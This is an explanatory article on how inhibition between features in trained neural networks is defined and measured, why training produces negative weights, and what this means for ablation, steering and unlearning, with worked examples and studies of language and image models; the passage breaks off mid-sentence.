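# Inhibition in trained neural networks and what it means for steering and unlearning

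## What it means for one feature to inhibit another

In an artificial neural network, inhibition means that one part of the network reduces the activity of another. The term comes from neuroscience, where an inhibitory neuron makes the neurons it contacts less likely to fire and an excitatory neuron makes them more likely to. Researchers who study the internals of trained networks use both terms, and some report that most of the interactions they find are inhibitory. This would matter to engineers who try to change a model's behavior by strengthening, weakening or deleting single components, because when they delete a component that was inhibiting another, the other can become more active.

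Whether one feature inhibits another depends heavily on what the researcher counted as inhibition. At least four different quantities are called "inhibitory", and one of them indicates excitation in the ordinary sense of the word.

### Activations, weights and features

Each layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers, called activations, and produces another list for the next layer. Each unit, or neuron, in the layer multiplies every activation it receives by a weight (a number set during training), then adds up the products and a constant called the bias. This total is the pre-activation. The neuron then applies an activation function to it to produce its output.

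The simplest activation function in wide use is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns a unit's pre-activation if it is positive and zero otherwise. Units with pre-activations of −0.1 and −50 therefore both pass zero to later layers. In *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) observed that this makes excitation and inhibition asymmetric in vision models, because a negative weight makes a difference only where there is some excitation for it to cancel. So they looked for images that excite and inhibit the same feature at once.

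Most current language models use a smoother function than ReLU. The transformer, the architecture behind them, started out with ReLU; BERT and GPT-2 moved to a curve called GELU, and a later function called SwiGLU is now widespread, as *Ghost in the Kernel* (2026) recounts. *Prox* (2026) lists Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral among the models that use SwiGLU. It computes two weighted sums of the same input, passes one of them through the function SiLU(x) = x / (1 + e^−x), and multiplies the results. SiLU has a soft floor: an input of −2 gives −0.24 and an input of −5 gives −0.03, so very negative totals still end up near zero. The multiplication makes it harder to read the sign of an effect from a weight. Raising a positive SiLU branch raises the product when the other branch is positive and lowers it when the other branch is negative, so the same weight can work in either direction. Some models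 still use a hard floor. The Nemotron-3 architecture, which *Training nGPT* (2026) adopted for its experiments, uses squared ReLU, which gives zero for every negative total and the square of the total otherwise.

Single neurons rarely stand for one recognisable thing, partly because networks pack in more features than they have dimensions (superposition), so that the features overlap and disturb one another (interference). Researchers therefore look for features in a different place, as directions in the space of activations. A feature might stand for the subject of the sentence being plural, or for the next word being a sport. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a second network trained to rewrite a list of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write this as

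x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + error,

where x is the list of activations, each v is a feature's direction, each f is how active that feature is on the present input, and b is a constant. Most of the f's are zero at any moment. Their dictionaries held 64 times as many features as the activations had dimensions, and the error term still accounted for between 1 and 15% of the variance. That leftover is worth remembering whenever someone reports a count of links between features, since whatever passes through the error term is not in the count.

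Ablation means removing a component's contribution to see what changes. Researchers do this by setting the component to zero or to its average over many inputs. Steering is the wider practice of increasing or decreasing a feature while the model runs, by adding to it or scaling it.

### Four uses of one word

In the simplest usage, an inhibitory connection is one with a negative weight. Negative weights are fixed properties of the network, so one can count them without running the model. Wang, Powell and colleagues (2022), in *Why do networks have inhibitory/negative connections?*, treat "inhibitory" and "negative" as synonyms. They also prove that if a network has no negative weights and its activation functions never decrease, raising an input can never lower an output. With such activation functions, one part of a network can therefore suppress another only if a path between them includes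 a negative weight.

Two negative weights in sequence can produce an excitatory effect. Suppose *a* has a negative weight to *c*, and *c* has a negative weight to the target. Raising *a* lowers *c*, and the target goes up because *c* inhibits it less. This is called disinhibition.

A negative attribution, by contrast, belongs to one input. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) define the link from one feature to another as the activation of the source times the weight between them. A weight of −3 from a source with activation 0.5 contributes −1.5, while the same weight from a source with activation 0 contributes nothing. There are weights between their features because the features come from a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that imitates what a layer computes. They also freeze attention patterns and normalisation, which would otherwise make contributions depend on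 one another, so the contributions flowing into a feature sum exactly to its pre-activation. Hamblin and colleagues compute a similar quantity by multiplying each earlier activation by its gradient, the rate at which the target changes when that activation changes. They total the positive and negative parts separately, which distinguishes a unit that receives +10 and −10 from one that receives nothing, though both end up at zero.

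*DifFRACT* (2026) gives an example from an image generator. The graph of links around a cat feature includes another feature that responds most strongly to the word "dog" and has many negative outgoing links. The paper calls this feature a suppressor and distinguishes its effect from a mere lack of activity in the features it acts on.

Most readers will take inhibition to mean a causal effect, rather than a weight or an attribution: the target falls when the source is raised and the rest of the network is allowed to run. This effect can differ in sign from the direct weight because it includes every path from source to target. For example, a source might feed both a target and a middle unit with weight +1, while the middle unit feeds the target with weight −2. The direct weight is positive, but as long as all three units are active, raising the source by 1 lowers the target by 1.

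Causal inhibition can arise without a negative weight if the activation function makes each unit's output depend on the other units' inputs. A softmax turns a set of scores into probabilities that sum to one, so raising one score lowers all the other probabilities. Hamblin and colleagues count this as a separate mechanism by which one class in an image classifier inhibits the rest.

If ablating a source lowers its target, the source was raising the target, and the link is excitatory. Marks and colleagues define the effect of an ablation as the output with the component set to zero minus the normal output, so the effect has the opposite sign to the link. But the literature does not keep to one convention. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, labels a link inhibitory when ablating the source lowers the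 target. About four in five links in the main experiment carry that label, although Kendiukhov also explains them as cases where the target depends on the source.

Fast approximations can also cause confusion about signs. Ablating every feature separately takes a lot of compute, so Marks and colleagues estimate each effect by multiplying the gradient by the change in activation. When a feature is ablated to zero, that change is minus its activation, so their estimate is the gradient-times-activation score with its sign reversed. Two papers can therefore compute the same product on the same model and correctly report opposite signs.

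### A worked example

Take a target with two sources:

target = ReLU(2*a* − 3*b* + 0.5)

The link from *a* is excitatory and the link from *b* is inhibitory. When *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5, the pre-activation is 2 − 1.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the target is 1.

| Intervention | Pre-activation | Target | Change in target |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ablate *a* | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Ablate *b* | 2.5 | 2.5 | +1.5 |
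| Ablate both | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Raise *b* to 1 | −0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| Raise *b* to 2 | −3.5 | 0 | −1 |

The source *b* has a negative weight (−3) and a negative attribution (−1.5). Raising *b* lowers the target, and ablating it raises the target. Ablating the source *a* lowers the target. Someone who called a link inhibitory whenever ablating its source lowered the target would therefore mislabel both links, calling *a* inhibitory and *b* excitatory.

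The effects of the separate ablations also don't sum to the effect of ablating both features. Removing *a* changes the target by −1 and removing *b* changes it by +1.5, which suggests that removing both should raise it by 0.5, but it falls by 0.5. The changes in the pre-activation column do add up, since −2 and +1.5 sum to −0.5. The target behaves differently because removing *a* alone lowers the pre-activation by 2, but the target can drop only by 1 before it reaches the floor. An engineer who predicted the joint effect by adding the two separate results would get its direction wrong.

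A smooth activation function does not fix this. With SiLU in place of ReLU, the separate changes are −1 and +1.58, and the joint change is −0.42.

As *b* rises, the target reaches zero at about *b* = 0.83, and further inhibition changes only the pre-activation. At *b* = 2, the weight from *b* is just as negative, but small changes in *b* do not affect the target. An attribution computed with the gradient of the target itself would be zero for both sources. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) showed that such scores also jump. For a unit with a bias of −10, gradient times input gives the input no credit just below the threshold and slightly more than 10 just above it. Measuring attributions at the pre-activation, as Ameisen and colleagues do, avoids the jump, but a large negative attribution can then describe inhibition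 that does not change the target's output.

Ablation can reveal an inhibitory link even when the target is at zero. With *b* = 1 the target is silent, and ablating *b* raises it to 2.5 because *a* is still exciting it. But if *b* is 0.5, *a* is 0 and the constant is −0.5, the pre-activation is −1.5 − 0.5 = −2. Ablating *b* raises the pre-activation only to −0.5, so the target stays at zero. (With SiLU the target would move by 0.05.) The inhibitory link has the same weight as before and *b* is as active as it was in the original example, but ablating *b* doesn't reveal the link on this input because there is no excitation for *b* to cancel.

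Redundancy also hides inhibition. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a small network in which two inputs both inhibit a hidden unit, which computes ReLU(1 − *i₁* − *i₂*), and the output is 1 minus that unit. When both inputs are 1, the hidden unit is 0 and the output is 1. Removing either input changes nothing, because the other is just enough to keep the hidden unit at 0. The gradient is also zero. Removing both inputs drops the output to 0, so someone who tested them only one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

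The sign rule for ablation holds only when the ablation lowers the source's activation. Setting a positive activation to zero always lowers it, but setting it to its average may not. If *b* averages 0.8 over many inputs, replacing its value of 0.5 with that average raises it, and the target in the original example falls from 1 to 0.1, as if an excitatory source had been removed. Units under GELU or SwiGLU can also have negative activations, and setting one of these to zero raises it, with the same effect.

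Ameisen and colleagues often go further than ablation and set a feature to the negative of its value. In the original example, this changes *b* to −0.5 and raises the target to 4, an increase twice as large as ablation produces. In the silent version, it raises the target from 0 to 1, revealing a link that ablation did not reveal. However, *b* might never take such a value in normal use, so the target's response is weaker evidence about what the network ordinarily does.

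### Why "which dominates" has several answers

Suppose a target receives ten links on some input. Eight are inhibitory and contribute −0.1 each, two are excitatory and contribute +1 each, and the bias is −1.5. Inhibition accounts for 80% of the links but only 29% of their total strength (0.8 out of 2.8). The pre-activation is −0.3, so the target is silent. Removing both excitatory links leaves the output at zero. Removing all eight inhibitory links raises it to 0.5, although removing any one of them alone has no effect.

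The evidence from brains is also mixed. Around 80% of the neurons in the human cortex are excitatory and 20% inhibitory, according to *Excitatory-Inhibitory Homeostasis and Diaschisis*, a review of the cortex after stroke. But recordings in awake animals found that the balance tips towards inhibition when the network is strongly driven, and Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues (2016) built their model of the cortex to match this in *Inhibitory control of correlated intrinsic variability in cortical networks*.

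The clearest figures for inhibition in artificial networks come from *Differential Backpack Language Models* (Skianis, Meladianos and colleagues, 2026). A Backpack is a language model that stores several fixed vectors for each word, roughly one per sense, and predicts the next word from a weighted sum of them. The original design doesn't allow negative weights, but the 2026 version does, so a financial context can give the river sense of "bank" a weight of −0.50 instead of ignoring it. In the trained model, these negative, inhibitory weights made up 45% of the total weight by absolute value.

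Skianis and colleagues then removed the negative weights from the finished model and rescaled the remaining ones. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 23.5 to 350. But a model trained from the start without negative weights reached 24.6, only about one point worse than the original. They attribute the difference to co-adaptation, meaning that the rest of the original model had adapted to the subtraction during training. The damage from ablating a component therefore measures how much a particular network has come to rely on it, and can vastly overstate how much the task requires it.

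The senses can't be sorted into inhibitory and excitatory types, as cortical cells can, because every sense took both signs depending on context. The negative share of a sense's weight ranged from 26 to 61%.

A count of inhibitory links also depends on which links the method can detect. The graphs of Ameisen and colleagues contain only features that are active on the prompt, and *circuit-tracer*, an open tool built on their method, computes attributions only for features with non-zero activation. If one feature silences another, both the silenced feature and the link that silenced it are missing from the graph. Ameisen and colleagues' scores for overall influence also either set negative links to zero or take absolute values. These scores correlated at 0.72 with the effects of real ablations on other features, which is a good result for measuring how much one feature affects another, but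 doesn't show whether it excites or inhibits it.

Looking at the raw weights instead brings the opposite problem, because they include many negative links that do nothing. Millions of features share the same space, so nearly every pair has some weight between them, and Ameisen and colleagues found large weights between features that are never active together and whose connection never affects anything. To filter these out, they multiplied each weight by a measure of how often the two features fire at the same time. But if one feature reliably silences another, the two never fire together, and the link scores zero however strong it is. As Ameisen and colleagues point out, the filter therefore leaves out the most effective inhibitory links.

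## Why training pushes weights below zero

Trained networks contain many negative weights, and researchers have found three separate reasons for them. First, a network needs some negative weights to compute certain functions. Second, the first steps of training tend to lower weights on average. Third, when features have to share dimensions, they interfere with one another less if their overlap is negative. Each reason holds within limits, but none implies that most links between features are inhibitory.

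### Some functions need a negative weight

Wang and colleagues proved that if a network has no negative weights and its activation functions never decrease, raising an input can never lower an output, whatever the biases are. This is because such a network preserves order. If each number in an input x is no larger than the matching number in another input y, then a first-layer unit's total for x can't exceed its total for y, since the unit multiplies these numbers by the same non-negative weights and adds the same bias in both cases. The activation function keeps that order, and so does every later layer.

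The exclusive-or function, XOR, doesn't preserve order. It equals 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise, so it rises from 0 to 1 when the first input becomes 1 and falls back to 0 when the second does too. To stay within 0.5 of the right answer, a network would have to output more than 0.5 at (1, 0) and less than 0.5 at (1, 1), which an order-preserving network can't do, however many layers it has. Large enough networks with weights of both signs can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, a property called universal approximation that they lose without negative weights.

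It takes very little to get past XOR. Wang and colleagues draw a network with three hidden units that solves it once a single output weight changes sign. An even smaller network also works:

XOR = ReLU(*x₁* + *x₂*) − 2 ReLU(*x₁* + *x₂* − 1)

Five of its six weights are positive. Other problems need more negative weights. To pick out a region enclosed on all sides, for example, Wang and colleagues use four hidden units and make four of the input weights negative. But the theorem requires only some negative weights, never a majority, and it concerns what a network can represent rather than what training will produce.

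The proof also doesn't cover the activation functions in most current language models. GELU and SiLU both dip below zero before they rise, so a network that uses either can have an output that decreases as an input increases, even without negative weights. The proof does extend to convolutional networks, max pooling and skip connections, which carry a layer's output past the layers that follow it.

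Wang and colleagues draw a parallel with evolution. The connections between a jellyfish's neurons are all excitatory, yet the animal can swim slowly while feeding and contract much more strongly to escape when something strikes it. They suggest that nervous systems with inhibition largely replaced purely excitatory ones because inhibition let them compute more functions.

### The first steps of training lower weights on average

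Shvetsov, Serkov and colleagues (2026), in *Bug or Feature²*, describe a cause that has nothing to do with the task. They consider a network with ReLU activations, random weights that average zero, and no normalisation layer that subtracts a mean. For a given input, each ReLU either passes its value on or outputs zero, so everything after a chosen layer acts like one fixed matrix. An active unit *i* in that layer adds its activation, multiplied by a list of numbers *vᵢ*, to the network's outputs. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient on the pre-activation of that unit is

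Σⱼ (*vᵢ* · *vⱼ*) *aⱼ* − *vᵢ* · *y*,

where *aⱼ* is the activation of unit *j*, *y* is the target output, and the dot multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results.

Before training, *vᵢ* is unrelated to the target and averages zero, so the term with *y* averages zero too. For an active unit, the sum is positive on average. Activations are never negative after a ReLU, and Shvetsov and colleagues prove that the average of *vᵢ* · *vⱼ* isn't negative either. When *j* is the unit itself, the product is the squared length of *vᵢ*, which is positive. The gradient on an active unit is therefore positive on average, so gradient descent, which moves against the gradient, lowers the unit's pre-activation. Less formally, an untrained network's output is noise, and turning down any active unit reduces that noise on average.

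Suppose a unit has an activation of 0.5, the target is 1, and the unit's weight to the output is equally likely to be +1 or −1. With +1, the output is 0.5, which is too low, and the gradient with respect to the activation is −0.5. With −1, the output is −0.5, which is further from the target, and the gradient is +1.5. The average gradient is +0.5, so training pushes the activation down on average, even though it pushes units with a +1 weight up.

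The gradient on an incoming weight is the unit's gradient times the activation arriving through that weight. If the previous layer also ends in a ReLU, this activation is zero or positive, so the downward push on the unit also pushes the weight down. With an incoming activation of 1 and a step size of 0.1, the weight in the example rises by 0.05 in one case and falls by 0.15 in the other, for an average fall of 0.05. Lower weights reduce the pre-activations, so more units output zero.

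The theorem holds strictly only at the start of training. As the network learns, the errors shrink and *vᵢ* starts to line up with the targets, so the push fades. Shvetsov and colleagues argue informally that most of the drift happens before then. They prove a similar result for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, but the proof relies on an approximation that holds when the network's outputs are small.

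### How well the drift holds up in tests

If the drift comes from the optimisation itself, it should appear even when there is nothing to learn. Shvetsov and colleagues trained a five-layer network on random inputs paired with random targets, and the average weight still became negative with ReLU, GELU and SiLU. The effect was strongest with ReLU, whose output is never negative. Consistent with the argument, the first layer's weights didn't drift, since its inputs haven't passed through an activation function. In another test, they kept only the largest activations in each layer and set the rest to zero. The drift was stronger when more activations were kept, and with only 10% kept, the average weight barely moved.

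Shvetsov and colleagues also tracked weights in the image classifier ResNet-18, the vision model MaxViT-Tiny and the speech-enhancement model MP-SENet. The expected gradient was positive in all of them, but in MaxViT-Tiny the weights drifted negative only with ReLU. With GELU and SiLU the weights drifted slightly positive, which the team tentatively attributes to the model's batch normalisation layers.

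They then measured what share of pre-activations was negative:

| Model | ReLU | GELU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fully connected network | 70.8% | 63.6% | 61.0% |
| The same with RMSNorm | 68.4% | 64.5% | 62.3% |
| The same with LayerNorm | 68.6% | 67.2% | 65.4% |
| ResNet with batch normalisation | 43.6% | 43.0% | 43.6% |
| MaxViT-Tiny | 79.8% | 70.5% | 70.2% |
| GPT-nano (124 million parameters) | 89.0% | 89.3% | not measured |

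Most of the figures lie between 60 and 80%. ResNet is the exception because its batch normalisation comes directly before the activation function and subtracts each unit's average over a batch of inputs, which removes any general shift. LayerNorm also subtracts a mean, but it averages across the units of a layer. The network that used it still had 65 to 69% negative pre-activations, so subtracting a mean somewhere in the network is evidently not enough to remove the shift. This matters for language models because Llama, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek all use RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract a mean.

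The table is weaker evidence of negative weights than it looks. MaxViT-Tiny had about 70% negative pre-activations with GELU and SiLU even though its weights had drifted upwards. GPT-nano had the highest share of negative pre-activations, but Shvetsov and colleagues didn't track its average weights. Inputs to the relevant GPT-nano layer ranged from about −6.7 to 7.5, so positive gradients don't imply negative weights there. Training can still lower the pre-activations in such a layer by pointing the weights away from the direction its inputs share, but this doesn't require more negative weights than positive ones. The layer's largest positive and negative weights were almost symmetric, at 1.25 and −1.26.

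A negative pre-activation also isn't the same thing as one feature holding down another. A unit that responds to something rare should be silent most of the time. Much of this silence seems to cost little: when Shvetsov and colleagues took a MaxViT-Tiny trained with GELU and switched it to ReLU, one further pass through the training data left its accuracy at 70.15%, against 70.30% before, with 74% of its activations at exactly zero. (With smooth functions the negative range isn't always idle, and in some language models it carries grammatical information.)

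### Weight signs in large models

A small drift in the weights can have a large effect on pre-activations. Suppose a unit receives 100 inputs, each with an activation of 0.5, through weights that follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. Half the weights are negative, and the pre-activation is negative half the time. If every weight falls by 0.01, the share of negative weights rises only to 54%, but the pre-activation is negative 84% of the time. Its average has fallen by 0.5, which is one standard deviation of the pre-activation, because the shifts add up across the inputs while the random differences between weights largely cancel.

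This kind of drift acts like a threshold that rises with the total activity of the previous layer. It suppresses the whole next layer about equally, unlike a link through which one particular feature suppresses another.

The available measurements of large models are consistent with a shift this small, or with none. They come from work on model compression, which depends on how many bits each part of a stored weight requires. *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (2025) reports that the sign bits in recent large language models have an entropy close to 1 bit, the maximum, and *NeuralZip* (2026) reports the same for a more recent set of models. *From a Lossless (~1.5:1) Compression Algorithm for Llama2 7B Weights* (2024) reports similar numbers of positive and negative values in that model. The entropy would be 0.72 bits if 80% of the weights were negative, but 0.995 bits if 54% were, so an entropy near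 1 rules out a large majority of negative weights but not a slight one. These measurements also combine many layers, so one layer's negative tilt could offset another's positive tilt.

*Sign Lock-In* (2026) found that weights largely keep the signs they receive at random initialisation, so most of the signs may not come from training. Training can still change the weights' magnitudes. Standard compression programs could hardly shrink the sign patterns of trained models, which suggests that the patterns contain little regular structure.

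In SwiGLU layers, the sign of a raw weight is also partly arbitrary. Each unit multiplies two weighted sums, after passing one of them through SiLU. Reversing the sign of every weight in the other sum and of all the unit's outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged, so counting negative weights in these layers doesn't measure how much inhibition there is.

### Why overlapping features favor negative interference

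Superposition gives a more specific reason for negative connections, because it concerns features rather than raw weights. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to squeeze a list of features into fewer dimensions and then recover it. Each feature *i* gets a direction *Wᵢ*. If only feature *i* is active, with value *xᵢ*, the network's reading of another feature *j* is

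ReLU((*Wⱼ* · *Wᵢ*) *xᵢ* + *bⱼ*).

The correct reading is zero. If the two directions overlap positively, feature *j* appears to be present when it isn't. If they overlap negatively, and the bias *bⱼ* isn't positive, the total is below zero and the ReLU removes the error. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) likewise treats positive overlap as the harmful kind.

The simplest case has three features, A, B and C, in two dimensions. If they are equally important and equally rare, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle, with directions of length 1 at 120 degrees to one another. Each pair then has an overlap of −0.5. With no bias, the readings are:

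| Active features | A, B, C before ReLU | A, B, C after ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| A = 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A = 1, B = 1 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A = 1, B = 0.4 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| A = 1, B = 1, C = 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the network recovers it exactly, with no false readings. When two are active, each reduces the other's reading to 0.5. If one of them is much weaker, its reading drops to zero, and if all three are equally active, they cancel out. This suppression is a side effect of storing three features in two dimensions. A and B are unrelated, though someone who saw only the row with B at 0.4 might well conclude that A is there to suppress B.

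The amount of error this causes depends on how often features are active together. If each of the three is active 5% of the time, independently of the others, then about one in twenty of the inputs with any active feature has two or more. At 1%, it is about one in a hundred. Smooth activation functions add slightly more error, since SiLU turns an input of −0.5 into −0.19, whereas ReLU turns it into 0.

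As the number of features grows, their overlaps can't all stay strongly negative. If we add *n* directions of length 1, the squared length of the sum is *n* plus the sum of the overlaps over all ordered pairs of different features. A squared length can't be negative, and there are *n*(*n* − 1) such pairs, so the average overlap can't be lower than −1/(*n* − 1). The triangle reaches this limit, at −0.5. For a thousand features the limit is about −0.001, so the overlaps in a large dictionary must average approximately zero or more.

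The share of overlaps that are negative varies even within the toy model. When features are moderately rare, Elhage and colleagues' networks store them in opposite pairs, and every nonzero overlap is −1. When features are rarer still, five of them can share two dimensions as a pentagon. Each feature then has an overlap of about +0.31 with its two neighbors and −0.81 with the other two, so only half the overlaps are negative. The networks learned a slightly negative bias, which cuts off the small false readings caused by the positive overlaps.

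Elhage and colleagues found that when features rarely or never occur together, networks tend to place them in opposite directions, where the interference does no harm. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trained a network on two sets of 100 features, with only one set in use at a time. The connections between the two sets included very large negative weights. On ordinary inputs these weights suppress nothing, because the features they connect are never active together. They could matter if an engineer artificially switched on a feature from the set not in use.

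Olah and colleagues use the term "interference weights" for connections like these, which exist only because features share dimensions. As a test, they trained two copies of a toy network from different random starting points. The connections that the task required were positive in both copies, but the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other, as one would expect if they were noise.

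Inhibition sometimes counteracts this noise. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to compute the absolute values of many features with too few neurons. In one solution, a neuron reads feature A with a weight of 2 and feature B with a weight of −½, then writes to their outputs with weights of ½ and 2, respectively. When A is 1, the neuron's value is 2, so it correctly adds 1 to the output for A but wrongly adds 4 to the output for B. In just this situation, another neuron strongly inhibits B's output and pushes it below zero, so the ReLU sets it to zero. This inhibition is causal, but it only corrects an error that arises because the two features share a neuron. Hamblin and colleagues showed in similar toy models that such inhibition can produce large attributions between unrelated features.

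### From negative weights to inhibitory links

In a language model, one feature usually influences another through many raw weights. The connection between them, sometimes called a virtual weight, is the dot product of the source's outgoing weights and the target's incoming weights. If the outgoing weights are (−1, −2) and the incoming weights are (−1, −1), every raw weight is negative, but the connection is excitatory, with a value of 1 + 2 = +3.

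The same arithmetic applies to longer paths. A path through two weights is inhibitory only if exactly one of them is negative. If a share *q* of the weights is negative, and the signs are independent, this happens with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*), which is never more than one half. With 60% negative weights, 48% of two-step paths are inhibitory. With 90%, only 18% are, and the rest are excitatory as long as the units in the middle are active.

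The average effect of a negative weight also depends on how often its source is active. A weight of −3 from a feature that is active at strength 1 on one word in 10,000 contributes −0.0003 on average. A weight of −0.1 from a feature active at the same strength on every second word contributes −0.05, more than 150 times as much. The rare feature may still strongly inhibit the target on the few words where it appears, but a list of the largest negative weights is a poor guide to what usually inhibits the target.

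In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) expanded a trained one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights between words, positions, features and predictions. They estimated each weight's effectiveness, which is how much the model's predictions would change without it, averaged over about 537 million tokens (words or pieces of words). The effectiveness of all the positive weights added up to 3.62 and that of the negative weights to 1.59, so negative weights accounted for about 31% of the total.

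That figure probably understates inhibition. For a weight *w* that acts directly on the score of a possible next token, the estimated change in the predictions is ½*w*² times the average of *s*²*p*(1 − *p*), where *s* is the activity of the source and *p* is the token's probability with the weight in place. If the weight has suppressed the token, *p* is already small. Suppose the token would have a probability of 2% without the weight, and the source's activity is 1. For a weight of −3, the formula gives 0.005, while the exact value of the quantity it approximates is 0.016. For a weight of +3, the formula gives 0.93, and the exact value is 0.55. The exact values still differ widely because a probability of 2% has little room to fall.

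Turner and colleagues' pruning results are consistent with this. The model's predictions generally degraded much less when they removed the least effective weights first than when they removed the smallest first. The exception was the negative weights from features to next-token scores. For weights that act on features, they calculated effectiveness differently, also counting cases where a weight keeps its target feature inactive.

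Inhibition can still be the main influence on a particular feature. One feature in the model responds to line breaks in computer code, and weakly to some other kinds of blank space. The preceding code excites the feature about equally in both cases, but strong negative weights from the other blank-space tokens raise the amount of excitation it needs to switch on. A list of the feature's largest positive weights would be misleading, because most of them come from positions in the text, and their effect is largely cancelled by other positional input that arrives through attention.

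## Negative weights in image classifiers

A duck's bill is yellow and curved, so it has much of what an image classifier normally uses to recognize a banana. Hamblin and colleagues asked what stops the network's banana feature from responding to the bill. If the bill excites the feature, something else in the picture, such as the feathers or the eye, may be inhibiting it.

### Images that excite and inhibit at once

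To find out what a unit detects, researchers usually look for the images that activate it most. The obvious counterpart for inhibition is to look for the images that push its pre-activation furthest below zero. Some made-up numbers for the banana feature show why this can mislead:

| Image | Excitation | Inhibition | Output | Output without inhibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | +9 | −1 | 8 | 9 |
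| Duck's bill | +4 | −5 | 0 | 4 |
| Brick wall | 0 | −20 | 0 | 0 |

The search would return the brick wall, where the feature would be inactive even without inhibition. Inhibition changes the outcome for the duck, whose total is only −1. Hamblin and colleagues point out that a ReLU outputs zero in both cases, so networks don't learn negative weights in order to produce very negative totals. The problem is worst in late layers, where a unit draws on many complex features. The lowest total there comes from combining whatever has a negative weight, whether or not it could be confused with a banana.

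This is why Hamblin and colleagues look for images that excite and inhibit a feature at once, which they call maximally tense images. They find them with two sums of attributions:

E = Σ max(0, *aᵢgᵢ*) and I = Σ min(0, *aᵢgᵢ*),

where *aᵢ* is the activation of an earlier unit and *gᵢ* is the rate at which the target's pre-activation changes with it. If the earlier units feed the target directly, *gᵢ* is just the weight, and E + I plus the bias equals the pre-activation. An image is tense when E is large and I is very negative.

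One of their cases is mixed3b:379, unit 379 in layer mixed3b of InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers published in 2014. The unit detects curves in one orientation. Earlier units that respond to matching lines and arcs excite it, and units that respond to arcs bending the other way inhibit it. A clean curve in the preferred orientation therefore gives a large E and an I near zero, while the opposite curve gives a small E and a very negative I. A patch where both kinds of arc meet gives a large E and a very negative I, so its total can be as close to zero as that of a blank patch, where E and I are both small.

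Hamblin and colleagues also split a tense image into two new images, one that reproduces only its excitatory part and one that reproduces only its inhibitory part. This lets a viewer see which patterns in the original excited the feature and which inhibited it.

In the conference abstract *Diverse visual feature selectivity is enabled through inhibitory feature surrounds*, Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2024) propose that inhibition lets an image classifier build varied and selective features by surrounding each one with things that switch it off. They tested this by cutting inhibitory connections. They argue that image classifiers are not fully explained by the usual account, in which a rabbit detector is built from detectors for legs, ears and eyes, and an eye detector from curves.

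### Testing inhibition in late layers

The images that most inhibit a late feature aren't always uninformative. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, looked at units in the last layers of classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photos in 1,000 classes. For each unit, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a small patch into a random corner. The patch was either random, one of those that activated the unit most, or one of those that activated it least. The average activations were:

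| Model | No patch | Random patch | Most activating patch | Least activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 3.88 | 0.94 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.24 |

The experiment adds an inhibiting patch to an exciting image. This creates a tense image, which avoids the problem with the brick wall. In VGG19, a convolutional network, the least activating patches cut activation by 68%, compared with 10% for random patches. The effect also appeared in ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, although even the most activating patches slightly lowered activation there.

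The patches also made sense to human viewers. In ResNet-50, units that supported one class were often inhibited by features of a closely related one. For example, a unit that helps identify Border Collies responded least to parts of Leonbergers, another dog breed. Hesse and colleagues illustrate this with three units chosen as important for particular classes, so these examples don't show how common the pattern is.

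They also tested an older method that describes what a unit detects with logical formulas, such as "water and not blue". Adding patches of what the formula excluded had about the same effect as adding random patches (2.51 against 2.53 in VGG19). Something that doesn't activate a unit may not inhibit it either.

Hesse and colleagues trained a classifier on photos of skin lesions in which every benign lesion had a coloured patch beside it, so the classifier learned to rely on the patch. The usual remedy is to penalise the classifier during training if the patch contributes to its score for "benign". After this training, the classifier recognised only 17% of malignant lesions in test images where they had the patch instead, because the patch still inhibited its score for "malignant". Penalising this inhibition as well raised the figure to 43%. On images without any patches, average accuracy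 rose from 77% to 81%, matching a classifier trained on unbiased data.

### Negative links that the task doesn't need

Tense images don't always reveal useful inhibition. In a toy model that Hamblin and colleagues built, where features share neurons, interference between unrelated features produces the same pattern in the two sums. In the absolute-value network described earlier, for example, setting feature A to 1 gives the output for B an E of 4 and an I below −4, the same pattern as if A were a duck's bill and B a banana.

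The inhibition in the duck example reflects a fact about the picture, that the yellow curve belongs to a bird, while the inhibition in the toy model only cancels an error. Any count of negative links or negative attributions will include both kinds, even if it leaves out the small ones. Comparing separately trained copies of a network might help distinguish them, since interference weights should differ between copies.

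A network can also learn unnecessary negative links without superposition. Hesse and colleagues trained a small classifier to detect whether an image contained a green pixel. Its "no green" output learned a negative weight from the unit that detects green, which makes sense. But pixels of other colors also came to inhibit its "green" output, although images in both classes contained 8 to 12 of them. Each unit's weights to the two outputs had opposite signs, though their strengths differed.

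The usual loss for classifiers encourages this. It turns the outputs into probabilities with a softmax, and the gradient on the weight from feature *i* to class *c* is

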